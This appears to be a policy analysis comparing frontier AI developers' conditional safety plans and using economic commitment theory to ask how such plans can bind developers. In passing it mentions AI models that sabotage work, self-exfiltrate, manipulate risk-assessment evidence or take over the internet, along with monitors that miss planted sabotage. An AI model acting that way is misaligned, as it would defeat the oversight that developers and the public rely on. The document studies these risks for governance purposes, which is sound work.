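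One completed goal shows how well this can work. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would develop a method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a January 2027 deadline and "moderate confidence" of meeting it. Anthropic finished in October. It compared its automated system with the best human entries on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, and the system did at least as well in all 24 combinations. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic graded its own work, but it had published the test, the date and its confidence beforehand.

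The goal for alignment, due on 1 October 2026, went less well. It included checking training data against Claude's constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. Anthropic also planned to test its alignment assessments on models it had deliberately made misaligned. It retired the goal on 19 October, reporting that the data checks had found nothing its other reviews missed and that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It is still considering which alignment goals would be most useful. This account is candid, but the only firm commitment left in that part of the roadmap is to keep the public constitution up to date.

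Anthropic also moved a deadline for studying extreme security from May to September 2026. It said it had put more urgent security work first, and that it now doubted whether isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". In adaptive planning terms, an assumption had weakened and the company changed its priorities. Anthropic later said it had broadly achieved the goal, though it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description.

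The security improvements in the roadmap may also come too late. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but the broad programme of improvements isn't due until July. If the early date is right, then for several months before the programme is finished, the company could have a model that powerful governments badly want to steal. Readers can see this gap only because Anthropic published both dates.

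### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets the High and Critical thresholds that OpenAI later applied to Astra. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to OpenAI's leaders and a committee of the board. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and keeps stronger protections than the rival.

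In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation. The processes in the new document apply to models OpenAI has released, and "in some cases" to internal models that might get around oversight. This qualification matters because the July break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test.

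The 30-minute rule is the closest OpenAI has come to a full adaptive plan, but it covers only one kind of danger. It has a signpost, a trigger, a response, a deadline and people responsible for checking the alarm. OpenAI's rules for slower dangers may be changing, since it decided in August to rewrite the Preparedness Framework and published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September.

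Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework includes a useful feature that Anthropic's policy lacks, an alert threshold for its tests. The threshold is meant to show that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing, much like the signalling value for Dutch dikes. When a model reaches the threshold, one or more company councils review and approve a response plan. The early warning gives the councils time, but they may have to settle the details under pressure.

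The company also lists its assumptions more openly than the others do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper that its researchers call a roadmap rather than a solution, assumes that current methods will continue to drive progress, that AI will not stop at human ability, that the timing is uncertain, that AI may speed up its own development, and that there will be no large, sudden jumps in ability. The last assumption is load-bearing, because a big enough jump could take a model past both the alert threshold and the dangerous level between two tests. A natural signpost would be how much each new model improves on the last.

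### Proposals to slow the frontier

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democracies would coordinate to limit the speed of unchecked progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He didn't propose halting training. He thought even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Any trigger for responding to that danger would therefore have to be ready well before the end of 2027.

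The essay did not specify how fast is too fast. In November, Amodei went somewhat further, outlining five principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before advancing its models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that it could lengthen over time.

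A proposal for a conditional pause or slowdown should say what starts it, what ends it and who judges. The 14-day wait specifies the first two, because it begins when training finishes and ends on a known date. But its length is fixed, and no stated finding would extend it. It is also too short for some of Anthropic's other checks. The company's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, so a new model could start improving its successors before a review of that length was complete. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave enough time.

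The delay to Anthropic's next model is vaguer. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking commentary, training will start in January 2027, but Anthropic will postpone it further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It has not said what would satisfy it. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

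Critics also disagree about who should judge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's reply that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, by contrast objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would hold the kill switch. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban specifies the response, but somebody would still have to decide which systems are too powerful.

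### The eight parts compared

| Part | Anthropic's policy and roadmap | OpenAI's 2025 framework and 30-minute rule | Google DeepMind's 2025 framework and paper | Amodei's pacing proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Manage catastrophic risks and make benefits exceed costs | Sufficiently minimize severe risks | Find and reduce severe risks before they appear | Slow progress so that safety work can keep up |
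| Assumptions | Scattered, such as how rivals will behave | Mostly in other documents, such as steady progress | Five, listed together | AI can be built safely, and extra time would help |
| Signposts | Capability tests and the speed of AI progress | Capability tests and monitoring alerts | Early-warning tests | Mostly undefined |
| Triggers | Four thresholds, without fixed tests | High, Critical, and an alert that staff can't disprove | Alert thresholds before the dangerous level | The end of training; other thresholds undefined |
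| Prepared actions | Specific for known weapons, more general for automated research | Safeguards, a halt to development, or a pause after an alert | A response plan that councils approve after the alert | A fixed wait |
| Lead times | None tied to the thresholds | 30 minutes for alerts | Some warning from the alert thresholds | 14 days now, 60 to 90 proposed |
| Owner | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with board and trust | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Several councils | Anthropic now, government under a new law |
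| Rule for revision | Risk reports every three to six months and a public log | Rewritten in 2025, with another rewrite decided on in 2026 | Three editions by late 2025 | More detail promised |

The critics' charge is too broad, because all of the developers have stated goals and some triggers, and Anthropic's rule for revision is better than those in many flood plans. The charge fits the pacing proposals better, though these are outlines for laws not yet fully drafted. Lead times are the weakest part throughout the table, except in OpenAI's rule for alerts and Google DeepMind's early warnings.

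### Beyond today's models, and when a safeguard fails

Anthropic's last and most demanding threshold is automated research. For AI at that level, the company plans closer monitoring, stronger security research and an outside review, but says it can't guarantee how safe such AI would be. It also warns that by then AI might do much of the research behind the risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence, so it recommends very high standards of proof. If nobody can meet those standards and a rival is close, the policy leaves the decision to the company's leaders, its board and its trust.

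Opponents of detailed plans can reasonably say that nobody knows how to write that part yet. That argument is weaker for safeguards that already exist, because a company can decide what to do if one fails. In non-binding plans from October 2024, for example, Anthropic described how it would detect a new jailbreak, patch the weakness, and adjust the model's instructions if a patch would take too long.

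Anthropic's policy has no comparable branch for a failed alignment assessment, although the company has a way to test for one. Suppose it deliberately trained ten misaligned models and its assessors passed three of them as safe. The policy could then require Anthropic to withdraw recent approvals that relied on the assessment and keep new models away from training code until the assessors had found the cause. The threshold of three would be debatable, but Anthropic could write this branch without forecasting superintelligence. Its objection to rigid lists is a good reason to leave the choice of future controls open, but it doesn't justify failing to plan for the failure of a current one.

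### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Outside experts were harsher in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first overall and in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. In existential safety, no company scored above C−, and most got D or lower.

The reviewers were especially critical of weakened promises to pause. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. According to the index, by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some had made pausing depend on competitors. The index also found that safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds,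 truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. For example, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. These findings largely match the gaps in the table.

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, went further, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Under Anthropic's policy, high risk no longer rules out a release if the company can argue that its own contribution is small, but the company must then publish its reasoning and get approval from the board and the trust. Russell is right that the absolute limit is gone, but the policy only permits such a release and doesn't quite amount to a plan to make one.

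The grades deserve some caution. Each reviewer chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute published only the averages, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Two of the reviewers, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur, founded advocacy groups. The institute's advice that Anthropic restore its promise to pause is partly a policy judgement, but anyone can check the claim that Anthropic no longer makes that promise.

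The index also came too early to cover the July break-in, Astra or the outside evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees to new Claude models since mid-October. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to adopt the approach too. This partly addresses the complaint about independent audits, although Mowshowitz says the companies are giving evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

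Anthropic may soon fill another gap. In its roadmap, it promises to provide either a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one. The roadmap gives no date for a new alignment goal.

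## How a conditional plan can bind the organisation that wrote it

An adaptive plan has to be open to revision because the company that wrote it expects to learn more. But a company that can revise its plan at any time can also do so when the plan conflicts with its interests, as critics say Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A plan that nobody could change would prevent self-serving revisions, but also useful ones.

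### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for levees. But once the houses exist, levees are worth their cost. People foresee this and build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. A law against building on the flood plain would have worked better.

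Kydland and Prescott assume that the government in this example wants what is best for society and knows what its actions will do. The problem still arises, because people act today on what they expect the government to do later. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a company promises to withdraw a model if it finds a dangerous flaw. Hospitals would arrange a substitute if they believed the promise, but they expect the company to keep the model running if enough of them depend on it, so they don't. When the flaw appears, withdrawing the model would harm patients, and the company may be right to leave it on.

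Governments bind themselves in some areas. Patent law fixes how long patents last, so inventors can count on them even though society would gain by letting everyone copy a product once it has been invented. A binding rule can also allow for different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in every case from rules that set out different responses in advance. An if-then commitment is a rule of the second kind, provided the company can't easily drop it.

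### When a simple limit is best

Binding is also useful if the people who will make the decision have different interests from the people the plan should serve. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied which choices people should rule out in advance when they know they will be tempted to spend too much, but will also learn later about needs they can't predict now. Locking away all their savings would remove the temptation but leave nothing extra for an urgent need.

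The answer is often a simple spending limit, where people must save a minimum amount and can do as they like with the rest. Small amounts of extra spending are worth allowing because they might reflect a real need. But a tempted person will sometimes want to spend more than even the most urgent need could justify, and forbidding that does no harm. The best limit is a little stricter, and also forbids some spending that the most urgent needs could justify.

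This works only if the more urgent needs don't become rare too quickly. Let θ be the urgency of the need, f(θ) how common that urgency is, and β the fraction of its proper weight that a tempted person gives to the future. A minimum-savings rule is the best possible one if

θ × f′(θ) / f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β) / (1 − β)

for every need below the point where the limit starts to bind. If β is 0.8, the right-hand side is −6, which most ordinary distributions satisfy. If β is 0.25, it is about −2.3, which is harder to satisfy. When the condition fails, a more complicated rule does better, such as one that also forbids some choices in the middle of the range.

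An invented example shows how this could apply to AI. Each month a company decides how many copies of a model may work without human supervision. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the company knows it. The company always wants 20 more than the right number, and the damage grows with the square of the error, which is the difference between the chosen number and the right one. A cap of 80 minimises the average damage. It binds when the right number is above 60, because the company would then choose more than 80, and the right number averages 80 in those months. The average squared error is 400 with no cap, about 293 with the cap, and about 833 if the number is fixed at 50 every month. If the company wanted 40 too many, the best cap would be 60. Amador and colleagues likewise find that stronger temptation calls for a tighter limit.

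The paper applies the result to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do, and to people who ignore how their choices affect others. An AI developer that bears only part of the harm it causes is in much the same position as the second group.

Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the theory's original propositions. As they explain in an earlier version, the original analysis had implicitly assumed that people withdraw some money in every period, whatever happens. The best arrangement can include a wasteful penalty, even for people with the most urgent needs. Someone designing a limit for a developer should therefore consider allowing the developer to exceed it with a penalty, as well as an absolute ban.

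Commitment and flexibility no longer conflict if an outsider can verify when flexibility is needed, because the rule can then specify the right action for each case. Trade agreements come fairly close to this. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how governments may set any tariff below a negotiated cap but can exceed it only after a costly check of their circumstances. Developers' triggers need such a check too, and much of the argument about enforcing them is over who would do it.

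### What a trigger is worth

Suppose that continuing a project gains 10, and that the harm to others is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The developer learns the harm before it decides. It should continue only if the harm is below 10. A developer that counts a quarter of the harm will continue until a quarter of it equals 10, which means until the harm reaches 40. If it continues whenever the harm is below t, the average result is

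(10t − t²/2) / 100 = 0.5 − (t − 10)² / 200.

| Who or what decides | Continues until harm reaches | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that counts a quarter of the harm | 40 | −4 |
| Developer that counts half of the harm | 20 | 0 |
| Ban on continuing | Never continues | 0 |
| Trigger set too high | 15 | 0.375 |
| Developer that counts 80 percent of the harm | 12.5 | 0.47 |
| Perfect trigger | 10 | 0.5 |

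Binding the first developer helps a great deal. Even a complete ban improves the average result by 4, and a badly placed trigger improves it more. But the developer that counts 80 percent of the harm would gain only 0.03 from a perfect trigger, and the trigger at 15 would make its decisions worse. The value of binding therefore depends on how biased the decision-maker is, so people who disagree about a company's motives will disagree about how firmly to bind it.

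Even an unselfish developer may count only part of the harm, because it accepts the argument that a rival would cause most of the same harm anyway. The developer is right to count less if that argument is true, but if the argument is wishful thinking, it affects the developer's decisions in the same way selfishness would.

The trigger is also worth much less if the developer can revise it. Suppose the first developer has a perfect trigger, but whenever it would prefer to continue past 10, there is a chance r that it drops the rule. The average result is 0.5 − 4.5r, which is below zero if r is more than one in nine. A developer this biased would have to keep to its trigger about 89 percent of the time to do better than a ban.

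### A registry of if-then plans

A company that files its plan with somebody else can't quietly change it. Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposes a Scenario Response Registry for this purpose in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). Mengesha argues that developers' frameworks lack robustness because they focus on preventing harm and largely neglect what happens when prevention fails. The frameworks may control a single company's releases well, but they give little guidance for an emergency that spreads between companies or from one kind of danger to another. One such emergency might involve a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but can't improve itself, leaving people unsure how serious the problem is.

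Companies in such a crisis may be discussing their responses with each other and the government for the first time. Mengesha wants them to exchange their plans beforehand, including the reasoning that leads from a warning to an action. As with if-then commitments, they wouldn't have to agree on how likely the crisis is. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough, even though they understood the danger.

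Mengesha overstates how firmly current frameworks commit companies to halt, since Anthropic has dropped its own commitment. But that withdrawal strengthens the argument for an outside registry.

A public authority would run the registry, and an independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them. Each plan would state the threshold for acting, the action, and the money or staff set aside for it. Plans would be dated and follow a standard form so that the registry's reviewers could compare them, find gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. The public could read most of the scenarios, but access to the plans might be limited to the authority and the organisations involved.

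Organisations with better plans might get lighter regulation, access to publicly owned computing power, or the right to bid for government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they reached a trigger and didn't act. The authority would update their scores over time, and those with poor scores could face more audits or have to hold more capital.

In the harm example, a bond of 7.5 would be enough to stop the first developer from continuing past the trigger at 10. Just past that point, the developer gains 10 by continuing and counts 2.5 of the harm, for a net gain of 7.5. A bond of 5 would let it continue until the harm reached 20, for an average result of zero. If the authority caught only half of the violations, the bond would have to be 15. A developer that writes its own triggers could also choose ones that will never fire, so the reviewers would have to reject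 these for a bond to work.

Mengesha concedes several drawbacks. False alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. Managers lose discretion they might need under competitive pressure, and they may prefer vague plans, which help them bargain with regulators and rivals. Organisations have to keep paying people to watch the signposts, or monitoring declines into occasional check-ins. They may also file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out, much like Clarke's fantasy documents. Companies might persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, or officials might add scenarios to extend their own powers.

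The first version could be modest, with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Mengesha thinks openness might improve coordination considerably even without legal force. That seems plausible for emergencies, when everyone wants to know what the others will do. It is less convincing for a long pause, because a company would already know what its rivals expected of it and might still want to carry on. The proposal also leaves open who would decide whether an organisation had reached its trigger, and a company about to lose its bond would dispute that decision.

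### Evaluators with access

Outside evaluators could make that ruling if they see enough of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. It wants the evaluators to be expert and independent, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

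METR's team has the most access, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

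OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the assessors are good choices but that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman promised. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

Evaluators can establish that a model is dangerous, but the developer still decides what to do about it. Miranda Bogen of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology made this point to Rubio-Licht for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). She wants standards for measurement, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House that OpenAI supports, would require embedded evaluators. Rubio-Licht argues that developers should also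 have to fix or withhold any model that fails its evaluation.

Publicity may still help even if nobody has the power to stop the first developer. If a published finding angered customers and staff enough that the developer counted half of the harm instead of a quarter, the average result would rise from −4 to zero.

### Safety cases before training continues

A rule can also require a developer to stop training unless it makes a convincing safety case. Missing or ambiguous evidence then halts training, just as it would keep Lindgren's model away from the training code, so the developer no longer gains by leaving a dangerous ability unconfirmed.

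How firmly a conditional plan binds a developer depends largely on who judges whether its conditions have been met. Anthropic's earlier policy required an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 no longer requires one. Even under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have judged its own argument. A developer that counts only a quarter of the harm could sincerely accept a safety case showing that the harm was below 40.

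In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant writes the safety case, and a government regulator can refuse permission for the work. An AI regulator would need staff who understood the models, and it might be biased towards caution, since people blame regulators more for accidents than for lost benefits. In the harm example, a regulator that counted the harm double would stop the project at 5. The average result would be 0.375, the same as with the trigger at 15. This result is slightly worse than leaving the decision to the developer that counts 80 percent of the harm, and far better than leaving it to the one that counts a quarter.

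### A legal duty to follow the plan

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's revenue had reached $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, which is more than $1 million every half hour. A single penalty therefore gives a company of that size very little financial reason to follow its framework, though a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

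The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and change them later. If the change is material, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. A company that finds its framework too burdensome can therefore rewrite it instead of breaking it. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so a promise that appears only in its better-known policy may not be enforceable under the law.

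| Device | Who decides whether the condition holds | Who may change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | The developer | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators publish a view, but the developer decides | The developer, within its agreement with the evaluators |
| Safety case that the developer judges | The developer | The developer |
| Safety case that a regulator judges | The regulator | The regulator or the legislature |
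| SB 53 | The developer at first, then a court if the attorney general sues | The developer for its framework, the legislature for the duty to follow it |
| Scenario Response Registry | Not settled | The organisation for its plan, the panel for the scenarios |

### Leaving room to learn

A developer should keep some power to change its plan, because its staff are often the first to discover that a rule is wrong, but it could control when changes take effect. Suppose Okafor's monitor misses seven planted acts of sabotage, two more than her trigger allows, and the product team proposes raising the limit to ten, arguing that the extra misses were harmless. The team may be right, but it also wants to avoid delaying a release.

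The company could let Okafor tighten the limit immediately but require a 90-day wait and approval from somebody with no stake in the release before loosening it. The company would still learn from the seven misses, but it couldn't use the new limit to excuse them. If the product team is right, the company would keep unnecessary restrictions in place for up to 90 days.

That could set the company back seriously when rivals release new models every few months, so it might want an exception. As with tariffs, it could allow one only after somebody else had checked the facts. For example, an outside evaluator might have to confirm that the misses were harmless before the limit rose early. The escape clause in Anthropic's earlier policy had no such check, so Anthropic itself would have judged whether its rivals' behaviour allowed it to carry on.
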